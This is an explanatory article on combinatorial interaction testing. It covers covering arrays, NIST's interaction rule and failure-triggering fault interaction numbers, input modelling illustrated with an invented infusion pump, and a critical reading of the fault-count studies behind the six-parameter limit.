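# Combinatorial interaction testing and the small number of inputs that trigger most software faults

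## Faults that need several conditions at once, and how covering arrays test for them

Combinatorial interaction testing is a way to test software and other systems that have far too many combinations of settings to try them all. The tester lists what can vary (such as the operating system, the type of account, or the size of an order), picks a few values for each item, and builds a short table of tests in which every combination of values for any two items, or any three or four, appears at least once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has promoted the method since the early 2000s and distributes a free program, ACTS, that builds these tables.

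Covering-array testing relies on the observation that one condition, or two together, cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. In *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (2016), the NIST researchers Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues wrote that they knew of no failure, in their own studies or anyone else's, that had involved more than six parameters. If the pattern holds for a given system, a small table of tests can find most of its defects. The tester needs only the system's inputs and outputs, not its code or internal design, which makes this a form of black-box testing.

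### Faults, failures and the conditions between them

Testers distinguish faults from failures, though everyday speech calls both "bugs". A fault is a defect in the program, a place where it differs from one that meets the specification. A failure is the wrong behaviour that a fault causes. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST tutorial, takes these definitions from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and adds that a fault may cause no failure, depending on the inputs and the path the program takes through its code.

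In one example, a few lines of code read a pressure and a volume. If the pressure is below 10, the program does some work and then checks whether the volume is above 300. If that is also true, it runs the faulty line. The program works correctly when the pressure is low and the volume is small, or when the pressure is high and the volume is large. The fault is always in the code, but it causes a failure only when both conditions are met.

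Pressure and volume are parameters here. A parameter is any input, setting or condition of the system that the tester can vary, and its values are the finite set of options the tester picks for it. One value often represents a whole range, so a single low pressure may stand for every pressure under 10. Some parameters describe the data going into the program, as pressure and volume do. Others describe the configuration the program runs on, such as the browser or the database, and for these the tester can repeat an existing set of tests on each chosen configuration.

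*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) introduced the term "failure-triggering fault interaction (FTFI) number" for the number of conditions that must hold together for a fault to cause a failure. Its example is a microwave oven whose control module fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, which gives an FTFI number of 2. A tester who tries High power for one, two and five minutes, and then 20 minutes on Low and on Medium, misses the failure because the tests include both values but never combine them.

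The more conditions a fault needs at once, the longer it can go unnoticed. Suppose every parameter has ten equally likely values. A given value then occurs in one run out of ten, a given pair of values in one out of a hundred, and a given combination of four in one out of ten thousand. This partly explains a problem that *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes as familiar to developers of large data-intensive programs. When use of an application jumps, components that have run for months without trouble begin to fail, because some new customers have records with a combination of values that nobody had entered before.

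### Why nobody can test everything

Exhaustive testing, which means running every combination of input values, is impractical even for a modest device. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo considered one with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each, which has 10^20 combinations. Testing them all would take about three thousand years at a billion tests a second. They estimated that most budgets allow a few hundred tests.

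A careful tester who can run a few hundred tests is often inclined to set every parameter to a normal value and then change one at a time. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997), in *The AETG System*, worked out what this misses, using a toy model of a telephone switch. The model has four parameters with three values each: the type of call (local, long distance, international), who pays for it, how the caller's phone connects to the switch, and whether the call succeeds, meets a busy line or is blocked in the network. That makes 3^4 = 81 possible scenarios. Changing one parameter at a time takes nine tests, one with all the normal values and eight with a single change, and together they include every value at least once.

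The nine tests cover a much smaller share of pairs of values than of single values. Four parameters form six pairs, and each of these has nine pairs of values, which makes 54 in all. The all-normal test contains six of them. Each of the other eight tests adds three, which pair its one unusual value with each of its three normal values. Together the nine tests contain 30, and the missing 24 are the pairs in which both values are unusual. Cohen and his co-authors then printed a different set of nine tests that combines the same values so that all 54 pairs appear.

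### One test, many pairs

Nine tests can cover 54 pairs of values because each test covers several at once. Every test must give every parameter a value, so a test of four parameters contains six pairs. Arranging the tests so that they repeat few pairs keeps the number of tests small.

The smallest useful case is the one with which *Combinatorial Software Testing* opens. An application has to work on Windows and Linux, on Intel and AMD processors, and with the two versions of the internet protocol, IPv4 and IPv6. That makes eight configurations, and four of them are enough to bring every value together with every value of the other two parameters:

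| Test | Processor | Protocol | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intel | IPv4 | Windows |
| 2 | Intel | IPv6 | Linux |
| 3 | AMD | IPv4 | Linux |
| 4 | AMD | IPv6 | Windows |

Any two columns of the array contain all four possible pairs of values. Three pairs of columns with four pairs of values each make twelve pairs to cover. Each test covers three, so the four tests cover all twelve with no repeats. At least four tests are needed, because any two columns have four combinations and each test can cover only one of them.

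The table omits four triples, including Windows with Intel and IPv6. If the application fails only on that triple, all four tests pass and the fault goes undetected.

Going from eight tests to four is a small saving, but the saving grows with the number of parameters because the number of pairs inside one test grows quickly. A test of the 20-input device contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. There are 19,000 pairs of values to cover, so at least 100 tests are needed. The AETG program of Cohen and his co-authors covers them in 180 tests, while testing every combination would take 10^20.

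A table of this kind is a covering array. Each row is a test and each column is a parameter. In an array of strength t, any t columns contain every combination of their values at least once. Testers call these t-way combinations. The four-row table has strength 2, and testing with arrays of strength 2 is called pairwise testing. Arrays of higher strength need more tests. The 2010 NIST tutorial uses the example of a word processor's font menu, with ten formats such as bold or underline that can each be on or off. The ten formats have 1,024 possible combinations, but an array of strength 3 covers every combination of any three formats in 13 tests. For the 20-input device at strength 4, Kuhn and his co-authors counted 48,450,000 combinations to cover. Each test covers 4,845 of them, so at least 10,000 tests are needed, and they expected about 20,000 in practice.

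Constructing a good covering array is a hard mathematical problem, but the tutorial gives a rule of thumb for its size. The number of tests is proportional to v^t log n, where n is the number of parameters, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the strength. Because n is inside a logarithm, adding parameters requires few extra tests. But with ten-valued parameters, each increase of one in t multiplies the number of tests by roughly ten, so testers have good reason to ask how small t can be.

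### From crops to compilers

Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*, trace such tables to the designed experiments that the statistician R. A. Fisher and his contemporaries developed in the 1920s to improve farm yields, in which the experimenter varies several factors at once according to a plan. Many such plans are orthogonal arrays, tables in which every pair of values occurs equally often. Mandl (1985), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares*, used a plan of this family to test Ada compilers. At AT&T, Brownlie, Prowse and Phadke (1992), in *Robust Testing of AT&T PMX/StarMAIL Using OATS*, used orthogonal arrays on an electronic mail product and found the approach more than twice as productive as conventional testing. Equal frequency helps statisticians estimate the size of an effect, but as Keizo Tatsumi of Fujitsu pointed out in 1987, a tester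 trying to provoke a failure needs each pair only once. Dropping the equal-frequency requirement turns an orthogonal array into a covering array, which exists for any mix of parameters and values, including many for which no orthogonal array exists. Researchers at Bellcore, an American telecommunications research company, built covering arrays into the AETG generator, which they described in articles of 1996 and 1997. It was still unclear how large t should be. NIST began to study that question in 1999 by counting the conditions involved in reports of real failures, and published a series of such studies up to 2004.

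### The argument for stopping at t

Testers who use covering arrays hope that a small set of tests might be as good as the full set, and Mandl was already trying to say when it would be. He wrote that if a tester planned to run all 256 combinations in one of his compiler tests but ran only 254, and all of them passed, hardly anyone would worry about the other two. Mandl ran only 16, because he judged that a compiler might well mishandle a particular operator, or an operator in one particular form of expression, but was less likely to fail for one pair of operand values and not another.

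Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, replaced Mandl's judgement with a number. They argued that if no fault in a system needs more than t conditions to cause a failure, then testing all t-way combinations is effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing. The 2004 paper repeats this argument almost word for word.

By assumption, each fault causes a failure whenever some set of t or fewer values occurs together, whatever the values of the other parameters. An array of strength t contains every combination of t values, and therefore every smaller one, since each smaller combination is part of a larger one. So for each fault, at least one test in the array has the values that trigger it, and that test fails. Exhaustive testing would produce more failing tests, but the extra ones would come from the same faults. For the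 microwave oven, an array of strength 2 must include a test that combines High power with 20 minutes.

The argument holds only if no fault needs more conditions than the tests combine, and Kuhn and Reilly acknowledged that, in practice, "we can never know in advance" how many conditions the worst fault needs. They relied instead on past failures. For example, if a type of application had a long failure history in which no failure needed more than five parameters, they thought testing all 5-way combinations was a suitable goal. In a 2004 version of the example, the maximum was four, but the recommended goal was still 5-way testing, one more parameter than any recorded failure had needed. Both recommendations assume that a new system will fail in the same way as past ones, so they are reliable only to the extent that the systems are similar.

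Kuhn and colleagues added in 2004 that the conditional requires variables to have a small set of discrete values. If a parameter is continuous or has thousands of values, the tester has to divide its range into classes and treat all the values in a class as alike. They call testing all t-way combinations of classes pseudo-exhaustive, and the result depends on the classes as well as on t. The pressure and volume fault has an FTFI number of 2, but a tester who represents volume by 100, 200 and 300 can run every pair without triggering it, because no test has a volume above 300.

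The other limit is that the software's behaviour must not depend on complex event sequences. A row of a covering array lists settings in no particular order, so a program that fails only when a user cancels after paying can pass a test that contains both actions. The 2004 paper mentions the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events ended in a deadlock of critical processes. Kuhn and Reilly wrote in 2002 that the method would not be effective for most real-time software or other software that depends on testing event sequences. The 2004 paper says only that it "may not be as effective", and both papers leave room for using it on subsystems.

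A covering array covers only t-way combinations of the parameters the tester has listed. Kacker and colleagues, citing Tatsumi, warn that faults involving factors or settings the tester did not choose may never appear. If the oven fails on High at 20 minutes only when the mains voltage is low, and voltage is not in the table, every test can pass, whatever the array's strength.

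## Listing the inputs and the values to test

A test campaign starts with writing an input model, because a tester needs a list of parameters to build a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as a set of parameters, a finite set of values for each parameter, and a set of constraints, which are rules about values that cannot occur together. Writing the model takes considerable knowledge of the system's users and surroundings.

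### An infusion pump with two faults

Take an invented example. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. It runs from the wall socket or from its battery, it has an alarm, and the hospital can load it with a drug library, a file that gives the highest safe dose of each drug. A tester describes the pump with four parameters of three values each:

| Parameter | Values |
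|---|---|
| Flow | low, medium, high |
| Power | mains, battery, low battery |
| Alarm | off, quiet, loud |
| Drug library | none, old, current |

That makes 3^4 = 81 possible cases. The pump has two faults that the tester does not know about. Fault A makes the pump deliver less than the set rate when the flow is high and the battery is low. Fault B makes it ignore the library's dose limits when the flow is high, the battery is low and the library is old. The FTFI number is 2 for fault A and 3 for fault B. Fault A causes a failure in 9 of the 81 cases, since the alarm and the library can each have any of their three values. Fault B causes a failure in 3 of those 9.

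An array of strength 2 is certain to include at least one of the nine cases that trigger fault A, but only an array of strength 3 is certain to include one that triggers fault B. Both guarantees hold only if the four rows of the table describe the pump well enough, and a tester can get those rows wrong in several ways.

### Finding the parameters

The easiest parameters to find are the ones a user sets, such as flow and alarm volume. The drug library belongs to the configuration, which someone at the hospital chose earlier, and the power supply belongs to the environment. *On the Identification of Categories and Choices for Specification-Based Test Case Generation* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2004) treats both inputs and environment conditions as factors that can change what a program does. One of its examples is a program that reads two whole numbers, m and n, from a file and prints 1/(m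 + n). Besides m and n, the status of the file is a parameter with three values (missing, empty or not empty), because the program has to respond sensibly in each case.

A program with few inputs can still have many parameters to test. A command that searches a file for a phrase takes only the phrase and the file name, but *Input Variables vs. Test Parameters*, a tutorial text, describes these two inputs with seven parameters, including the length of the phrase, the number of blanks in it, whether the file name is valid, and whether the phrase occurs in the file. The seven parameters have 2,592 combinations of values, but 19 tests cover every pair of values and 218 cover every combination of four. With only four of the seven parameters, the figures would be 16 and 144. The three extra parameters therefore add 3 tests for pairs and 74 for combinations of four, so a tester who is unsure whether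 a characteristic matters can usually include it without making the test set too large.

Internal state is harder to list from outside. Borazjany, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing of ACTS*, used NIST's ACTS program to generate tests for ACTS itself. When they imported a file of tests, ACTS stored some wrong values internally without any visible error, and failed only when they next told it to build a set of tests. Testing the import function alone had not exposed the fault. The researchers found it because they also ran sequences of up to six operations. A comparable parameter for the pump would be its recent history, such as whether it has just restarted or has been running for days.

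The tester may also overlook a parameter, like the mains voltage in the microwave oven example. Suppose the pump's bubble detector misreads at high flow when the pump is more than 2,500 metres above sea level. A tester in a coastal city could run all 81 cases without triggering this fault, which would then appear when the pump was used in a helicopter ambulance. A tester in a mountain town would see every high-flow test fail and would blame high flow alone. Adding altitude to the table is easy once someone has thought of it, but testing it takes a pressure chamber or a trip to high ground.

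### Splitting ranges into values

A covering array needs a short list of values for each input, so the tester groups the possible flow rates into classes and picks one value from each. Suppose the pump accepts whole numbers of millilitres per hour from 1 to 1,000, and the tester defines low as up to 10, medium as 11 to 100, and high as above 100. The tester then picks 5, 50 and 500.

As with the pressure and volume fault, the chosen values can miss the trigger. If a low battery can drive the motor properly up to 600 millilitres per hour, fault A appears only above 600, and no test at 500 will expose it. A specification helps testers find some boundaries. *Contributions of tester experience and a checklist guideline* (Poon, Tse and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a university system that decides whether a student may graduate. The rules require 120 credits, so the tester splits the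 possible credit totals at 120. No specification would mention the pump's boundary at 600, because it exists only because of the fault.

Testers partly protect themselves by adding values at the edges of each class, where programmers often make mistakes. For flow, these are 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and 1,000. The value 1,000 would expose fault A even in the version that starts at 600. Using six flow values instead of three doubles the number of possible cases to 162. It also doubles the smallest possible pairwise array, from 9 tests to 18, because each flow value must be paired with each of the three power values. Extra values therefore add many more tests than extra parameters do. In an interview with LogiGear Magazine, Kuhn of NIST called the choice of values critical unless a variable has only a few discrete values. He said all test methods have this problem, and that he did not yet know whether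 combinatorial methods were more sensitive to it than others.

The tester should also try values that the system ought to reject, such as a flow of −5 or a damaged library file. When a test contains two invalid values, one can hide the effect of the other. If the pump stops with an error message on finding the damaged file, it never reads the flow, and the test shows nothing about how the pump handles −5. Borazjany and colleagues added constraints by hand so that no test contained more than one invalid value. Five of the 15 bugs they found came from tests with an invalid value. In one, ACTS accepted a blank space as a value, and in another it accepted an impossible range of numbers. In a dissertation on this kind of testing, Foegen (2021) proposed adding a separate set of rules to the input model to mark which values and combinations are invalid.

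There is an opposite danger, that the array contains no ordinary valid input. *Input Variables vs. Test Parameters* gives the case of a password that must exceed a certain length, contain a digit and contain a special character. With three yes-or-no parameters, four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Long enough | Has a digit | Has a special character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
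| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no |

None of the four tests uses a valid password, so a program that rejected every password would pass them all. The tester has to add a valid password by hand or raise the interaction strength to 3.

### Constraints

Most real systems do not allow every combination of values. A generator that does not account for these constraints will produce tests that nobody can run, and the permitted pairs those tests were supposed to cover will be lost with them. Qin and colleagues give an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 configurations. In their example, Internet Explorer on Linux cannot use the local network, which rules out two configurations and leaves 34.

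In the same interview, Kuhn gave a stricter version, in which a tester needs constraints to prevent any test that specifies Internet Explorer on Linux. That rule would remove four configurations from the example instead of two. The two textbook illustrations differ on whether this pair of values can exist. Which one is right depends on what users do, since some people run Windows programs on Linux through compatibility software.

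A wrong constraint can hide faults, which is far worse than wasting a few tests. Suppose that, according to the pump's manual, the pump will not start a high-flow infusion on a low battery. A tester who trusts the manual forbids the pair, which cuts the 81 cases to 72. The nine lost cases are the nine that trigger fault A, including the three that trigger fault B, so the tester could run all 72 remaining cases and see no failure. But the pair can still occur, because the manual describes only the start of an infusion. A nurse can start one at high flow on a full battery, and the battery can run low an hour later.

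Borazjany and colleagues met a milder form of the problem with ACTS, which has both a graphical interface and a command line. The graphical interface disables the values field for true-or-false parameters, but command-line users can still enter values for them. A constraint based only on the graphical interface would have removed combinations that command-line users can produce, so the researchers kept those combinations to test how the command line handles bad input.

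The same approach would work for the pump. If the manual rules out a combination, the tester can try to produce it by every route a user might take and check that the pump prevents it. According to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019), there has been less research on identifying constraints and keeping them up to date as the software changes than on building arrays that satisfy them.

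### How the input model changes the FTFI number

A fault's FTFI number depends on how the tester describes the system as well as on the fault itself. In the pump's table, "low battery" is one value of the power parameter. Another tester might just as reasonably list the power source (mains or battery) and the battery's charge (full or low) as separate parameters. Triggering fault A then requires high flow, battery power and a low charge, so its FTFI number rises from 2 to 3, and fault B's rises from 3 to 4. The pump hasn't changed, but a pairwise array no longer guarantees a test that triggers fault A.

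Relations between inputs are harder to handle. Suppose the pump has two flow sensors, and its software divides by the difference between their readings, so it crashes whenever the readings are equal. If the input model has a parameter "readings equal", with values yes and no, one condition triggers the fault, and any test with the value yes will find it.

If the model has only the two raw readings, the FTFI number is hard to determine. Each failure involves two readings, which suggests 2. But any pair of equal readings triggers the fault, so there are as many triggering pairs as possible readings, and a tester who has grouped the readings into classes may not include any of them. If the test values for both sensors are 5, 50 and 500, a pairwise array includes three pairs of equal readings and exposes the fault. No array of any strength will find it if the values are 5, 50 and 500 for one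 sensor and 6, 60 and 600 for the other.

Chen and colleagues chose the more useful description for their program that prints 1/(m + n). Their parameter is the sum, with the values zero and not zero, and the model leaves out m and n themselves. They could do this because the formula is in the specification. A tester working from outside the pump has no such hint that the difference between two readings matters, and could only guess that it does.

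This also affects the counts behind the interaction rule. An analyst who reads a failure report and records "two conditions" has decided what to treat as one condition, and another analyst might have recorded one or three. The limit of six is therefore useful to a new tester only if their input model describes the system in about as much detail as the analysts used when counting.

### What testers leave out

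There is little evidence on how well people list inputs and choose values to test in practice, and much of it concerns students. *Analysis of Mistakes as a Method to Improve Test Case Design* (Eldh, Hansson and Punnekkat, 2011) examined about 500 test cases that some 50 master's students had written for a small personal budgeting program. Only 30% of the students came near a proper analysis of the inputs, and none grasped the whole range of what a user could enter. The program treated nearly everything the user typed as plain text, but 80% of the students didn't understand this and designed tests as if it only had to handle letters and digits. When the exercise called for boundary values, only 10% ran all three inputs the technique requires.

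The students were novices working without a specification, and Eldh and colleagues acknowledged that the teaching might be partly to blame, so the percentages do not carry over to professionals. The researchers then graded how often each kind of mistake occurred in a selection of industrial test cases, without compiling full statistics. They graded missing specifications of valid and invalid inputs as frequent, along with the habit of testing only the most obvious input. They attributed this habit mainly to time pressure, because testers had many requirements to confirm and used the first valid input that would confirm each one.

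Chen and colleagues studied how people turn a written specification into a list of parameters and values. They gave students commercial specifications in ordinary prose, for a wholesaler's credit sales, a bank's card purchases and an airline caterer's meal orders, and catalogued their mistakes. Some students left out parameters or values. Others listed parameters that had no effect on the system, or classes that overlapped, such as "up to 100" and "100 and over" for flow. Still others grouped values that the program treats differently, or split values that it treats the same. Only splitting is harmless, because it adds tests without hiding any faults.

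They also wrote a checklist for spotting the mistakes, but it was not a full method for identifying parameters and values. Six years later, Poon and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no systematic technique for doing this from an entire specification written in ordinary language, the kind most commercial projects have.

Experts find the work slow too. Borazjany and colleagues came from NIST and the University of Texas at Arlington, which developed ACTS, yet they called modelling its inputs the main challenge of their study. They built 19 separate input models, which produced 1,105 tests. ACTS offers five algorithms for building arrays, and they tested only the most commonly used one, leaving the others for later. This was a reasonable way to limit the work, but it meant that no test could reveal a fault in the other four. The tests ran about 88% of the program's statements, and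 the researchers gave the untested algorithms as one reason the rest did not run.

### Drafts by language models

Grochtmann and Grimm, who devised a widely used way of splitting inputs into classes, concluded in 1993 that the job is creative and that probably nobody could ever fully automate it, according to Poon and colleagues. Language models have since made it easy to automate a first draft. Deborah Furman, Eitan Farchi and colleagues at IBM presented an early attempt, *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation using Large Language Models*, at IWCT (2025), a workshop on combinatorial testing.

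The language models easily supplied the parameters and values for common testing scenarios, but the first drafts still needed work on the constraints and on which parameters might affect one another. The researchers then prompted the models for additional use cases, which helped to fill these gaps. They called the combined result a base model and said its main advantage was that people with less knowledge of the subject could produce one.

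Missing constraints are probably less of a problem than missing parameters, because a tester discovers a missing constraint on trying to run an impossible test, and nothing similar reveals a missing parameter. A language model trained on a great deal of text about medical devices may well suggest altitude as a parameter for an infusion pump, and a hospital engineer may not. But the engineer may know that nurses on one ward unplug the pump to move patients, which may not be written down anywhere. It seems best for the tester to write a list before looking at the model's draft, and then to look hard at any item that appears in only one of them. This comparison won't reveal items missing from both.

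Another approach starts from recordings of a system in use. *Reverse Engineering for Input Modeling* describes an attempt to infer input models from network traffic, for systems whose source code and documentation the tester cannot get. Its premise is that input models are often unavailable in real-world settings and are expensive to create and maintain. A combination that appears in recorded traffic certainly occurs in use, even if the manual rules it out. But the recording contains only what people sent while it was running. The rare values that a covering array is supposed to combine are the least likely to be in it, and the tester would have to add them by hand.

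## Choosing how many inputs to combine: the record of observed faults

Once the input model is written, the tester has to choose the strength of the covering array. This is easy for the infusion pump, which has only four parameters. An array of strength 4 is the full set of 81 cases, and most testers could run them all. With 20 parameters, or 200, the tester has to stop well short of the full set. Testers usually choose a strength at or near the largest FTFI number found in old failure reports.

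### Reading a number from a bug report

An FTFI number is one person's interpretation of a report that someone else wrote for a different purpose. Some reports are easy to interpret. Fögen and Lichter (2018), in *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing*, quote one about a ventilator that could fail when the altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and the delivery rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Few people would disagree that this fault involves two conditions.

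Other bug reports leave more room for judgment about how many conditions trigger the fault. In 2002 Kuhn and Reilly examined the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, and they illustrated their procedure with Mozilla bug 106763, "Subscribe window is blank until you enter a search term". They counted one condition, that the user has opened the subscribe window. Another analyst could reasonably count two, the open window and the empty search field.

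Kuhn and Reilly listed further sources of error, some of which make the counts too high and others too low. People who reported Apache failures often attached a list of their configuration settings, many of which may have had nothing to do with the failure. If someone listed six settings and only two mattered, the count was 6 instead of 2. Kuhn and colleagues confirmed in 2004 that they had made conservative assumptions when a report was unclear, so some of the high counts are probably overestimates.

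For Mozilla, the count of conditions could instead be too low. Its bug reports named particular functions in the code, and the analysts counted a call to such a function as one condition, even though the function might have set several. Some Apache reports identified the trigger only as a particular web page, and the analysts couldn't tell what about the page triggered the fault.

### The six datasets behind the rule

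The 2010 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues collects results from six studies. Each figure below is the percentage of failures triggered by the given number of conditions or fewer.

| System | Reports counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 of 342 | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Mozilla browser | 194 | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Apache server | 171 | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
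| NASA Goddard data system | 329 | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | not stated | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS module (planted faults) | 41 faulty versions | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

A covering array of strength 2 is certain to trigger the failures in the column headed 2, an array of strength 3 those in the column headed 3, and so on, as long as the tester's input model includes the conditions involved. Each array will usually trigger some other failures by chance.

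The medical figures come from 15 years of recalls that manufacturers of software-controlled devices reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. Most of the devices were small or medium-sized. Only three of the 109 countable recalls involved a fault that took more than two conditions to trigger, and the percentages imply that two of these faults took three conditions and one took four.

The NASA reports came from the development and integration testing of a large system that collects, stores and analyses scientific data. NASA's staff had described in writing how they found and resolved each fault, so the analysts had more detail than a recall notice provides. None of the reported failures needed more than four conditions to trigger it.

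The other two rows rest on different kinds of evidence. The network security figures come from K. Z. Bell's 2006 dissertation at North Carolina State University. According to Fögen and Lichter, Bell took fault characteristics from a public database of security flaws and built simulations from them. TCAS is the traffic collision avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Researchers planted errors in one of its modules, which has 12 inputs, so the row reflects their idea of a realistic mistake. Nobody reported how many of the planted errors needed only one condition to trigger them.

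Only the Mozilla and Apache rows reach six. In the original 2002 figures, 0.6% of the Mozilla failures and 3.6% of the Apache failures needed six conditions, or one report and about six reports. The well-known maximum of six therefore rests on about seven bug reports, nearly all from Apache, where people had attached those long lists of settings. Apache also has no failures at exactly five conditions, an odd gap in a series that otherwise falls steadily, and unchecked lists of settings could well have produced it. If even one setting in each of the seven reports was irrelevant, the largest FTFI number in the table would be 5. However, the Mozilla conditions may have been undercounted, in which case its true numbers would be higher. Nobody has published a recount.

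Kuhn and Reilly pointed out that covering arrays work only if the triggering conditions are few and the tester can also list them beforehand from the specification. They considered the second requirement more of a problem. In the Apache reports, the same condition often appeared in several failures, but in the Mozilla reports almost every condition was unique. A tester would have needed to think of nearly all those conditions and put them in the input model to reach the 100% at the end of the Mozilla row.

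A few other early studies looked only at single conditions or pairs. For the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, tests covering all pairs of values detected 88% of the bugs in the correctness and convergence of its plans, but only about half of those in its interfaces with other components. Jiantao Pan tested the system calls of 15 commercial operating systems and found that single values triggered more than 80% of the errors he detected.

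### Failures that nobody could count

The medical study left out 233 of the 342 recalls because they didn't contain enough information to tell how many conditions the failure needed. The 97% in the table covers only the other 109. If all the uncounted failures needed three or more conditions, pairwise testing would be certain to trigger only 106 of the 342, or 31%. If none of them did, the figure would be 99%. The true figure is presumably much nearer 99%, but it's hard to say how near. When a manufacturer can state exactly what makes its device fail, the trigger is probably simple, so the uncounted failures may well tend to have more complicated triggers.

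Most of the other studies filtered their reports in a similar way. The 194 Mozilla bugs were all those that developers had marked as verified, fixed and critical. Developers generally have to reproduce a bug to fix it and verify the fix, and a failure that needs two conditions is easier to reproduce than one that needs seven. The count excluded reports that ended with "could not reproduce". Some of the Mozilla and Apache reports that passed the filter were too vague to classify, or described setup mistakes by users.

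### Finished products and products in development

Kuhn and colleagues were surprised to find that failures in software still under development generally took more conditions to trigger than failures in the medical devices or in the commercial operating systems that Pan had tested. Two or fewer conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the medical device failures, compared with 93% for the NASA system, 76% for Mozilla and 70% for Apache. They had expected faults to be harder to trigger in finished products, because testers should already have removed the easy ones. They noted that this idea is called the "Heisenbug" hypothesis, which holds that bugs in released systems tend to be transient and hard to reproduce.

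They described this as holding at every level, but the figures published in 2010 contain an exception. A single condition was enough to trigger 68% of the NASA failures and 66% of the medical ones. With 109 recalls, that two-point gap is about two devices, so it means little.

Some famous failures of finished systems also had simple triggers. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because it had a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, which caused a numerical conversion to fail. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that brought down the ship's network. Testers could have exposed either fault by trying one more value.

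These records do not establish that finished products generally have simpler faults. Kuhn and Reilly suggested that the contrast they saw might arise because the medical sample was smaller, its reports were less complete, and a browser is larger and more complex than most medical devices. Sources also disagree about which systems were finished products. The 2010 tutorial lists Mozilla and Apache as development or beta releases, but Kuhn's slides *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describe NASA's as the only development data and the others as released products. The network protocols were certainly in wide use, yet they had by far the fewest one-condition failures of the five systems for which NIST has a figure.

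### Later counts

The tutorial also gives figures for 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash or block a service. This is by far the largest dataset, but the tutorial keeps it separate from the others because it covers only one kind of failure. Two studies of database and server software followed in 2016, and Fögen and Lichter added a study of an insurance system in 2018.

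| System | Reports counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service vulnerabilities | 3,045 | 93 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Apache and MySQL | not stated | 9 | 47 | 75 | 97 | 100 |
| MySQL | 242 | 49 | 86 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Insurance system | 212 of 434 | 76 | 95 | 98 | 100 | |

The row for Apache and MySQL, a widely used database program, comes from *How do bugs surface?* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2016), which examines the conditions that expose a bug, including the workload, the application and its environment. The row for MySQL alone comes from *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016). Fögen and Lichter reprinted both sets of figures from a NIST compilation, and the table uses their version.

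The two rows partly concern the same program, but a single condition was enough to trigger 9% of failures in one and 49% in the other. Apache's share of the combined row can't easily explain this, since Kuhn and Reilly had found 42% for Apache. The researchers probably selected different reports and counted different things as conditions. Counting the state of the environment as a condition gives higher numbers than counting only what the user typed. Pairwise testing would be certain to trigger 47% of the failures according to one row and 86% according to the other, so the choice of analyst can matter more than the choice between strength 2 and strength 3.

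Kacker and colleagues sorted the MySQL bugs into Bohrbugs, which are simple and easy to reproduce, and Mandelbugs, which involve at least one indirect factor, such as timing or the state of the surrounding system, and are much harder to reproduce. Mandelbugs took more conditions to trigger, on average. The researchers concluded that covering arrays can still find them, provided the indirect factors are present during testing.

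The insurance study is the most open about what its authors left out. Fögen and Lichter examined 683 bug reports from the development of a system that manages life insurance policies, and found that 434 of them described actual failures. Of these, 176 occurred whatever the input was, because one system passed values to another in the wrong fields. Another 38 depended on timing or on the order of events, and eight were too vague. That left 212 to count, of which 162 needed one condition, 40 needed two, six needed three and four needed four. (The paper prints 96% for two conditions or fewer, but its own counts give 95%.)

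One of the 38 excluded failures occurred when a user searched for a customer, opened the customer's details, edited the birthday, pressed cancel, and edited the birthday again. Because these five steps must happen in order, no covering array of any strength is certain to trigger the failure. Nearly one in eleven failures in this project were of this kind. The low numbers in the tables therefore apply only to failures that depend on which values are present, regardless of their order.

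Fögen and Lichter separately examined 51 failures caused by invalid input. In 41 of them, the invalid value alone triggered the failure, and none needed more than three conditions. In one of the more complicated cases, an error message about an invalid bank account stayed on screen after the user corrected the account number, but only if the customer paid by direct debit and was the person responsible for the premiums. They warned that nobody on the project had made a point of testing invalid input, so testers may have missed harder cases. Still, a tester with a limited budget could reasonably use a lower strength for invalid tests than for ordinary ones.

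Bugs that depend on configuration options also tend to involve only a few of them. The Variability Bugs Database is a public collection of 98 manually verified bugs that appear only in some configurations of the Linux kernel, the BusyBox toolkit, the Apache server and Marlin, which is firmware for 3D printers. According to *A Variability Fault Localization Approach for Software Product Lines* (2021), 41 of the bugs involve a single option and the other 57 involve two to five. Even five is a small number compared with the kernel's total, which is about 3,500 to 5,500 options depending on the version. Half of the 98 bugs need at least one option to be off, so testing with every option switched on would miss them.

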